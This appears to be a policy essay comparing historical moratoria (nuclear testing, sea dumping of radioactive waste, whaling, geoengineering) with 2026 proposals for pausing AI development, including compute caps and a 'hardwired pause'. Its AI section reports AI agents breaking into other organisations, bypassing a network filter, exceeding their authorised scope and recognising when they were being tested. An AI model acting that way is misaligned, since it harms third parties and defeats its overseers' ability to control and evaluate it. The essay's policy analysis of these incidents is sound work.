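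Negotiators in Geneva were trying to turn the pause into a treaty, but they could not agree on inspections. Instruments could detect most underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted teams to visit the sites of suspicious events. In the early 1960s it usually asked for 20 visits a year, which Burr and Montford explain as a sample of 20% of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. When the Soviet Union accepted inspections at all, it usually offered three.

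These figures imply about 100 unidentified events a year. Suppose the Soviet Union hid five tests among them and inspectors chose sites at random. The offer of 20 visits would have given inspectors about a 68% chance of reaching at least one test, and the offer of three about 14%. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events, and even an uncertain chance of detection might have deterred a government that feared exposure. American officials later judged eight to ten visits enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

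Eisenhower also saw inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society, while Khrushchev feared that foreign inspectors would discover how weak his country was. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between transparency and security in other arms control talks. New American data suggested that underground tests were harder to identify than the Geneva scientists had thought. The data turned out to be wrong, but they delayed the talks and gave opponents of a ban an argument. By spring 1960 the negotiators had narrowed their differences to the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the Paris summit that might have settled these points failed.

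The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. In a statement archived by The American Presidency Project, the White House complained that it had done so "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". The United States answered with an underground test two weeks later but did not resume atmospheric testing until the following spring. Together, the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

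The main design lesson of the case is that banning explosions but not preparations gave a lead of several months to the government that decided first to break the moratorium. Better detection would not have helped much, since Moscow did not try to hide its tests once it resumed them. A rule requiring several months' notice might have reduced the advantage if both sides had kept to it.

### From the partial ban to the moratoria of the 1990s

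The three governments eventually agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests, which they could not verify. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963 and in force that October, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. It largely ended radioactive fallout from American and Soviet testing, but Burr and Montford argue that it helped the arms race by making underground tests routine. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that some of these tests leaked radioactive gas across borders. Both superpowers largely escaped public criticism for the leaks.

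France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported ratification on condition that underground testing continued and the United States improved its own monitoring.

In August 1985 the Soviet Union began a unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests. It extended the pause several times while the United States kept testing, and ended it in February 1987. A second attempt went better because the Cold War was ending. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France stopped in 1992, resumed in 1995 for a final series of six tests despite worldwide protests, and then stopped permanently. China held its last acknowledged test in July 1996.

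By then negotiators had finished most of the work on a comprehensive treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), adopted that September, forbids all nuclear explosions, including those underground. Its drafters wanted no country with significant nuclear technology to stay outside, so they required 44 named states to ratify it before it could enter into force, which gave each of those states a veto.

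### Where the test moratoria stand in late 2026

The treaty is still not in force. Tonga's ratification in summer 2026 brought the number of parties to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

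States have nevertheless carried out fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has openly tested since 1996, so their moratoria have lasted about ten times as long as the one that collapsed in 1961.

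The moratoria on nuclear testing are now under more strain than at any time since then. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start tests "on an equal basis". AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) quotes Russia's deputy foreign minister as saying that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reported that a Russian diplomat, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated the threat of a response in November 2026 while urging nuclear-armed states to observe their moratoria strictly. As of that month, no nuclear power had openly resumed testing.

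The most specific American allegation concerns a possible nuclear test at China's Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO (2026), which is preparing to run the test-ban treaty, confirmed that its sensors recorded two very small seismic events there, 12 seconds apart. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. The data are not enough to determine whether a nuclear test, a chemical explosion or an earthquake caused them.

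The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve such cases, but inspectors have no legal power to carry them out until it is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising an inspection in Namibia, according to Chernenko's interview with the CTBTO's head in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. States that refuse to ratify the treaty because they doubt it can be verified are holding up these inspections, which are its best means of verification.

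There are partial remedies. The NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, announced that the US government set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to recognise small nuclear explosions. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for the treaty, proposes voluntary transparency measures at former test sites. China has called on the United States to renew the five powers' joint commitment, according to the association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

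It is hard to say how much of the restraint since 1996 the treaty explains. Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join, so the moratoria have some legal support. The RSIS paper argues that the years of compliance have themselves created a norm that makes a test politically damaging. But testing also became less valuable. The older nuclear powers have data from hundreds of past explosions and can use computer simulations, and the United States, which conducted more than half of all tests, would probably gain less from a new round than China would. The American threats will test the norm if states come to see testing as more valuable again.

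### Radioactive waste: a pause that became a ban

A moratorium on dumping radioactive waste at sea had less support at first from the states most affected, but it eventually led to binding law. The London Convention of 1972 already banned dumping highly radioactive waste, but allowed countries to dump less radioactive material with a permit. Britain did so regularly in the north-east Atlantic. In February 1983 the parties voted 19 to 6, with five abstentions, to suspend all dumping of radioactive waste while scientists reviewed its effects. Two small Pacific states, Kiribati and Nauru, had asked for a permanent ban.

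The resolution was not binding, and Britain, which had voted against it, planned to continue. British transport unions then refused to handle the waste, and the 1983 operation did not take place. The moratorium might have failed in its first year without the unions' refusal.

The scientific review was meant to settle the dispute over dumping. In 1985 the experts reported that they saw no technical reason to treat the sea differently from other places to put such waste, which was not the answer opponents of dumping wanted. The parties then left the issue undecided, extending the suspension without a time limit and asking for further studies, including on legal, social and political questions.

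Two events in 1993 helped bring about the ban. A Russian government report revealed that the Soviet Union had secretly dumped nuclear waste, including reactors, in Arctic and Pacific waters for decades while telling other governments that it did not. In October, the Russian navy poured about 900 tonnes of liquid waste into the Sea of Japan, in view of Greenpeace campaigners. Japan and the United States backed a permanent ban, and in November the parties adopted one by 37 votes to none, with five abstentions. It took effect in February 1994 for every party except Russia, which did not accept it until 2005.

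The moratorium had no means of detecting Soviet dumping, which became known because a new government in Moscow disclosed it. Ten years without dumping had forced the countries that complied to store their waste on land, so by 1993 a permanent ban cost them little extra.

### Whaling: a temporary measure that stayed

The IWC adopted its moratorium in July 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. It set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season and promised to reconsider them by 1990, after a full assessment of whale stocks.

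Whalers killed more than 60,000 large whales a year for much of the early 1960s. By the early 1980s, after stocks had collapsed and the IWC had cut its quotas, the annual catch was roughly 13,000. Since 1990, commercial and research whaling together have taken fewer than 2,000 whales a year, and about 800 in 2023. These figures exclude subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples, which the moratorium allows. Most of the decline therefore happened before the moratorium, though the moratorium probably stopped the industry from growing back as some stocks recovered.

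Countries that wanted to keep whaling found several legal ways to do so. The whaling convention lets a member exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days. Norway did this and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to cut Japan's access to American fishing grounds. Iceland did not object in time, so it left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium.

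Japan instead continued whaling under a provision of the convention that allows any government to issue permits for killing whales for scientific research. The convention also requires the meat to be processed, and Japan sold it. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's Antarctic programme at the time, which had killed about 3,600 minke whales, was not "for purposes of scientific research". Japan redesigned the programme and returned to the Antarctic the following year. In 2019 it left the IWC, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

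These exits may have helped the moratorium survive, even though they make it look weak, because the countries that cared most about whaling could continue on a small scale without persuading the others to lift it. The moratorium also survived because its opponents never had the votes to end it. In 1994 the IWC accepted a scientific method for setting cautious catch limits, which supporters of whaling had expected to satisfy the original condition. The members have never used it, because they could not agree on inspection and many had come to oppose all commercial whaling.

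### A moratorium in name: geoengineering

In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision on geoengineering, meaning large-scale interventions to counter climate change, such as reflecting sunlight or fertilising the ocean so that it absorbs more carbon. They agreed that no such activities that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for them and the risks have been properly considered. They made an exception for small studies in a "controlled setting". Campaign groups called this a moratorium, and many journalists followed them.

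The decision's wording is much weaker than the name "moratorium" suggests. It "invites" governments to "consider" its guidance, according to their national circumstances and priorities. Decisions of this kind are not normally binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention. Those who give the text more weight point out that nearly every other state accepted it by consensus and that the parties have since reaffirmed it. That support could influence how courts and governments interpret states' existing legal duty to avoid environmental harm, but it does not make the decision a prohibition.

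The decision's scope is also unclear. Almost any outdoor activity "may" affect biodiversity, and the text sets no size limit for a small study. In July 2012 a company working with a Haida village spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific off Canada, hoping to increase salmon numbers and sell carbon credits. Canadian authorities investigated under their own law on dumping at sea because the decision had given nobody the power to act. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, the successor to the dumping convention, agreed on binding rules for ocean fertilisation, but the rules have not taken effect because too few states have ratified them.

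### What separated the outcomes

The pauses that turned into workable rules involved a small community or a single funder, and a forum was preparing the next step. But the number of participants cannot be decisive. The test moratorium of 1958 collapsed even though only three governments took part, fewer than in any other international case here. The IWC's moratorium has lasted for four decades, although its members include dozens of countries with opposing interests. A single funder helps because it can decide for everyone it pays, whereas the three rival governments could each decide for themselves, as competing AI developers can.

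Clearly defining the banned activity seems to help more with detecting breaches than with preventing them. Nuclear explosions are easy to distinguish from other activities, yet the 1958 moratorium still failed. A precise definition matters most when nobody has the power to interpret the rule. The gain-of-function pause was vaguely defined but held because the NIH could rule on each doubtful project. The geoengineering decision is also vague, but it has no such authority behind it, so governments and companies interpret it for themselves.

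Having a forum work on a successor rule doesn't guarantee that the rule will replace the moratorium either. Negotiators were still meeting in Geneva when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. Whaling scientists produced a successor rule, but the members of the International Whaling Commission never used it. A forum can settle how an activity should resume much more easily than whether it should. At Asilomar, nearly everyone wanted the research to restart and disagreed only about the precautions.

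The cases better fit the explanation that a moratorium holds when its most reluctant participant loses little by waiting. Biologists lost a few months, and Britain could store its waste on land. In 1961 the Soviet Union was in the middle of a crisis and believed it was behind in nuclear weapons. By the 1990s the nuclear powers needed tests much less. This explanation is somewhat too convenient, since it is easy to decide after a moratorium has failed that a participant had a lot to lose by waiting. France resumed testing in 1995 when it had little need to, and stopped again within months.

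Designers can reduce what participants lose by waiting if they exempt the work participants value most, as the NIH did with some of its virus projects and the 1963 treaty did with underground tests. But the 1963 exemption allowed nuclear testing to continue for three more decades.

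## Pausing AI development and deciding when to resume

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, paused parts of their work after their models broke into other organisations' computers. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. The US and Chinese governments have declined to slow AI development, so nobody has yet tried a long or legally binding pause. Proposals for such a pause differ mainly in whether they would restrict training runs or chips, and in how the restriction would end.

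### The open letter of March 2023

In its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, signed at first, and many thousands more signed later. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported that few people expected a pause soon, and no leading developer announced one.

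The letter set a minimum length for the moratorium, but it gave no test for which systems were more powerful than GPT-4 and named no body to check compliance. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, complained that it contained no real proposals beyond getting together to work on the problem. In *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, Villasenor (2023) objected that no American agency had clear legal authority to order such a stop and that any order would be challenged in court. The government would also have to rely on companies to report on themselves, and he thought it could hardly detect a violation without a whistleblower.

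Even people who feared AI doubted that a six-month pause would help. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 account of a debate among them, reports that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the letter's proposal. Most people thought developers needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause would have stopped very little.

*Coordinated Pausing*, also from 2023, proposed tying a pause to a discovery instead of a date. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause related work and notify the other developers, who would pause too. They would then study the capability, add precautions, and resume only once they met set safety thresholds. In 2026 companies did stop work after dangerous discoveries, but each did so independently.

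### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed an incident in July, when its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

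On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking capability, the highest in its safety framework. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that at this level the framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the framework's Critical standard. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached this level and specifies the safeguards that end the halt.

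Later that month OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The two-week pause covered training that prepared its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the researchers who tested Astra had told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe. Around half the time, the model could tell that it was being tested.

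By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a broader pause. For its most capable models, it stopped "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use", so it also restricted running them. Accounts of the trigger differ. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, cites OpenAI's report of an agent that bypassed a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. AP instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

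A few days later, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had made a different kind of decision. It had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This kept the model from the public, but OpenAI had already trained it and still had the weights.

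On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

| Pause | What stopped | What came before it | Length |
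|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent's escape past a network filter, or the probing of government sites | Until OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |
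| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release | Failures to stay within authorised scope | No new date |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests | Breaches of three organisations | Several weeks for the environments |

OpenAI's August pauses are the only ones discussed here with a clear public end. The September pause has no end date and depends on OpenAI's own confidence, so only OpenAI can say when its condition is met. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of what had stopped. In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could in future confirm that a training run has stopped, if the companies give them access to the right records.

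Both companies' safety rules also depend on what their rivals do. Rodriguez describes a 2025 change to OpenAI's framework that lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A player in a trust dilemma behaves this way when it doubts that others will hold back. The companies still paused some work that summer, which suggests that they can hold back for a few weeks despite competition, but they have not tested whether they could do so for a year.

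### Calls to slow down, and who refused

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors and called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. The timing is a fair reason for suspicion, but people with less to gain from Anthropic's reputation share the concern. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this statement asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became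 necessary. It did not ask for an immediate pause. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay in September. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes his argument that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make AI safe. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI also said they supported slowing down, though they disagreed about how.

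President Trump rejected the idea because he wants to keep the American lead over China, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the calls as fearmongering. Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, which probably made Beijing less receptive to his case. The two governments have since agreed to hold talks on AI, but neither has agreed to slow down.

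Smaller developers have a different objection. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, told the American broadcaster NPR that a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. He puts his institute's own model about six months behind the leaders. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), which carries NPR's report, also describes a lawsuit in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow development. Whatever the suit's merits, companies that coordinate a pause among themselves in the United States risk breaking antitrust law. Villasenor objected in 2023 that no agency clearly had the authority to order one. Congress could largely solve both problems by passing a statute.

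ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, which would make China less likely to overtake the United States. Chinese developers can now train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and read about promising techniques. They would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. The article estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones but would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow closely. It concludes that limits on American companies' compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This argument is reasonable for a slowdown, but it does not extend to stopping for several years, because a rival 14 months behind would eventually catch up even without anyone to follow.

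In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a milder measure, a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example that share is 64% before any limit. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle of AI systems improving AI, by about a year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more durable. Larsen's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has also described a full pause as a stopgap. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests enforcing a pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. That rule leaves little to interpret, so it might avoid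 the disputes over scope that arose during the gain-of-function pause.

### Why a cap on training compute weakens

A longer pause would need a rule that governments can enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China forbid training above a set number of FLOP while people continue to use current, safe AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) uses this design as his model and asks how governments could lose the ability to carry it out. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt.

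Better algorithms are one way a fixed cap on training compute can become less restrictive. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. These gains compound, so after two years a training run at the cap would achieve as much as a run 9 (3²) to 3,600 (60²) times its size would have achieved when the cap began.

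Regulators would have to lower the cap at the same rate to keep it as strict as it was at first. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall within two years to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ on the low estimate and about 2.8 × 10²¹ on the high one. A single chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could complete a run of 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in about 80 days. Barnett accepts that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

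The estimates differ so much partly because researchers measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate based on the falling price of running models that achieve a fixed score on a science test. After adjustment for cheaper hardware, efficiency rises by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 6.8. In a separate study, the researchers who made that estimate retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The changes that help at any scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6, or roughly 9% a year.

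| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective scale of a fixed cap after 2 years | After 5 years | Time until the cap is ten times looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 27 years |
| 3 times | 9 times | 243 times | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 778 million times | 7 months |

The last row assumes that the fastest estimated progress would continue for five years under a regime meant to slow it, so it is not a forecast. The first row is probably too optimistic, because a cap on the size of training runs might prevent some of the gains that depend on scale but would not affect those that already apply to runs of the permitted size. Plausible rates lie between these two, and at those rates a cap would need regular tightening to stay effective for even a few years.

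Tightening the limit has its own drawback, because each reduction brings more companies and smaller clusters of chips under the rule. Barnett therefore concludes that governments would also have to restrict research into more efficient training to hold AI back for more than a few months. Inspectors might interview researchers regularly about their work. He thinks this might be feasible because few people can advance the frontier, and somebody would probably notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. But interviews would help much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. A rule about what researchers may discover is also vaguer and more intrusive than a limit on the number of operations.

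Developers can also get around a training cap by using more compute for inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes techniques that reach frontier capabilities without additional training compute, for example by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A cap that permits more capable models would also leave other countries less time to react to a violator. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI models already help to build their successors, so the last steps towards a dangerous capability take less time than earlier ones.

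### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers at universities and other institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada released a working paper that proposes restricting chips instead of training runs. They call the idea a hardwired pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained it in an interview with Nautilus, and three of the paper's authors set it out in an article for Mint. It would work in this order:

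1. Governments register existing AI chips and check that their owners do not use them to train new frontier models.
2. Manufacturers stop producing chips that can train frontier models.
3. They produce inference-only chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but leave out or restrict operations that training needs. Some designs would build a single approved model into the chip itself.
4. As the new chips become available, owners retire the old ones.

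People could keep using AI during the pause, so it would cost much less than switching data centres off. Chips with a built-in model already exist, but few companies want them because a better model soon replaces the one they contain. During a pause, models would go out of date more slowly, which would make such chips more attractive. Another suggestion is to create internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work.

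The plan depends on a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on the German company Zeiss for their mirrors. China has tried to build its own complete supply chain but still needs foreign components, according to Fithian. A handful of governments could therefore restrict the supply of new chips even before every data centre was open to inspectors.

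Fithian also argues that evaders would have to cheat on a huge scale. He estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra, and says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. This answers much of Villasenor's worry about detection, at least for the largest runs. The authors concede that a small model trained on one computer might be impossible to detect.

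Cheating would take fewer chips as algorithms improved. On Fithian's figures, training Astra took at least 400,000 to 600,000 chip-months, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 40 to 60 months to repeat it. If efficiency tripled every year, then after two years the same cluster would need about four to seven months. By the end of a ten-year pause, ten chips could do it in about a month. That would only reproduce a model from before the pause, and algorithms would probably improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. Still, the falling chip requirement explains why the authors make the pause's length depend on training efficiency. They say it could last a decade or more, but on Barnett's range of estimates that looks optimistic unless governments also restrict research.

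Existing chips are another weakness, because a pause might not last if governments failed to count enough of them. Fithian says the tools for verifying what these chips are doing are still in development. The new chips also might not prevent AI from improving itself. A model on an inference-only chip could not train a successor there, as Holliday says, but it could still do research. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress in algorithms through inference alone. Anyone with hidden training chips could then use the results. Letting the chips run only approved models would help if those models were poor researchers, but governments would have to start the pause before better researchers existed.

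Fithian and Holliday assume that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing too. Holliday thinks the United States could also pause alone for a while to encourage China. If a superpower refused to join, the others could slow it down by withholding equipment, but Fithian expects that to be much harder than getting its agreement. Holliday says political will may be the hardest part of the plan, but that it may change if AI-enabled cyberattacks cripple critical infrastructure. Both authors also warn that the companies with the best models at the start could become privileged monopolists, as smaller developers fear. They say regulators would have to stop these companies from exploiting their position.

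The idea has support outside the group. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, claims that American voters want a pause on AI itself and that policy should target chips.

### Whether progress would jump when a pause ends

A pause on training alone does not stop people from producing computing hardware or inventing better algorithms. Critics therefore fear an overhang, unused potential that builds up during a pause and that developers exploit all at once afterwards. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the argument, each model developed without a pause is a little more capable than the last, so developers can find and correct problems in relatively simple systems, whereas the first new model after a pause might be far ahead of anything people have experience with.

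Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 1.5-billion-fold increase in training compute over fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. If unused capacity accumulated at that rate during a pause, developers could make their next training run about 4.5 times larger after one year and about 1,900 times larger after five. This is close to a worst case, because companies would have less reason to buy chips that they could not use for training, though demand for inference would sustain some of the growth.

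Designers of a pause could prevent much of the accumulation by restricting hardware as well as training, as the hardwired pause would. Few chips capable of training would be left when the pause ended, and manufacturers would need time to make more. Designers could also raise a compute cap in small steps, so that developers had to work through the intermediate models. Both methods need an agreement that stays in force after the pause ends, because a company or state that ignored the steps could still jump ahead.

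*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) questions whether fast progress after a pause is worse. Its model distinguishes the danger of having a risky AI system around, which grows with time, from the danger of each advance to a more capable one. If compute keeps growing during a pause, the developer later moves faster and spends less time with the risky systems. A twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard during the wait and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. A later pause helps less, because the developer has to wait with a more dangerous system. Pauses that start after month 12.8 increase the total risk.

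The result depends on the assumption that moving twice as fast makes each month exactly twice as dangerous, so that speed does not change the total danger of the advances. This assumption conflicts with the overhang argument. If people need time to learn from each system, moving twice as fast makes each month more than twice as dangerous, and the paper acknowledges that catching up quickly could then add risk. Its more useful lesson may be about timing. A pause that begins when models are already dangerous leaves people exposed to those models while they wait, though only if the models stay in use or could escape.

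Growing compute also makes a pause harder to maintain. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China pause frontier development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how long either country would have to react if the other secretly moved ahead. The more chips each side has, the faster a secret project can make the same progress, so the reaction time shrinks even if both sides comply. A limit on new chips would also help preserve that time. In the paper's model, the cost of monitoring largely determines how long cooperation lasts. Doubling that cost makes an agreement unworkable from the start, while halving it sustains cooperation until month 31.8, about half of Plan A's five years.

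A large overhang might also turn a temporary pause into a permanent one. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if everyone can foresee a dangerous jump at the end of a pause, society may keep extending it to avoid the jump. The whaling moratorium similarly outlasted its original purpose, though for moral and political reasons. People who want AI development to resume eventually therefore have a reason to decide on the conditions for resuming at the start.

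### Conditions for lifting a limit

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares ways to end or loosen a cap on training compute. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement and that a few states outside it have some ability to develop frontier AI. He rates each condition for relaxing the cap by four standards: accuracy (how well it tracks whether AI has become safe to develop), verifiability (how clearly everyone can tell that it has been met), how much sovereignty it leaves to states, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully. The ratings are his own judgement.

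| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
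| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He reasons that governments willing to sign would regard AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s, and would therefore accept more intrusion. That is a large assumption when neither the United States nor China has agreed even to slow down. Less worried governments might care most about sovereignty and so prefer easy withdrawal, the option with the lowest combined score for accuracy and verifiability.

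Progress in preparedness is the only condition Finke rates high for accuracy. It covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with AI. A council of experts might decide when progress is sufficient, but its members and the governments could disagree about which risks matter. A technical test would be clearer. Finke describes one in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and none of them succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Whether a model passes such a test can depend on how many people try and for how long, and Astra's ability to recognise tests is another problem. A negotiator would have to write these details into the condition.

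Waiting for a period without AI-related incidents looks easier. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident deliberately, and safe behaviour by permitted models is little indication of how stronger ones would behave. Finke himself calls the absence of incidents weak evidence, so his medium rating for its accuracy seems generous.

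Finke recommends combining several of these conditions. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. After extraordinary events, a party could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a state outside the agreement started to build one, a signatory that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready.

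Finke's argument relies on two treaty periods that he gets wrong. He says the Washington Naval Treaty had a minimum term of about 14 years, but then says Japan gave notice at the end of a "24-year period". Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936, nearly fifteen years after it was signed in February 1922, and after that date until two years after any party gave notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for all parties two years later. Finke also says the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a six-month notice period, but Article X requires three months, so his proposed four months would be slightly longer.

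The naval treaty is also weaker support for his reasoning than he thinks. He cites its relative success to argue for leaving out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could develop frontier AI. But any party to the treaty could end it by giving notice, without giving a reason, and Japan did.

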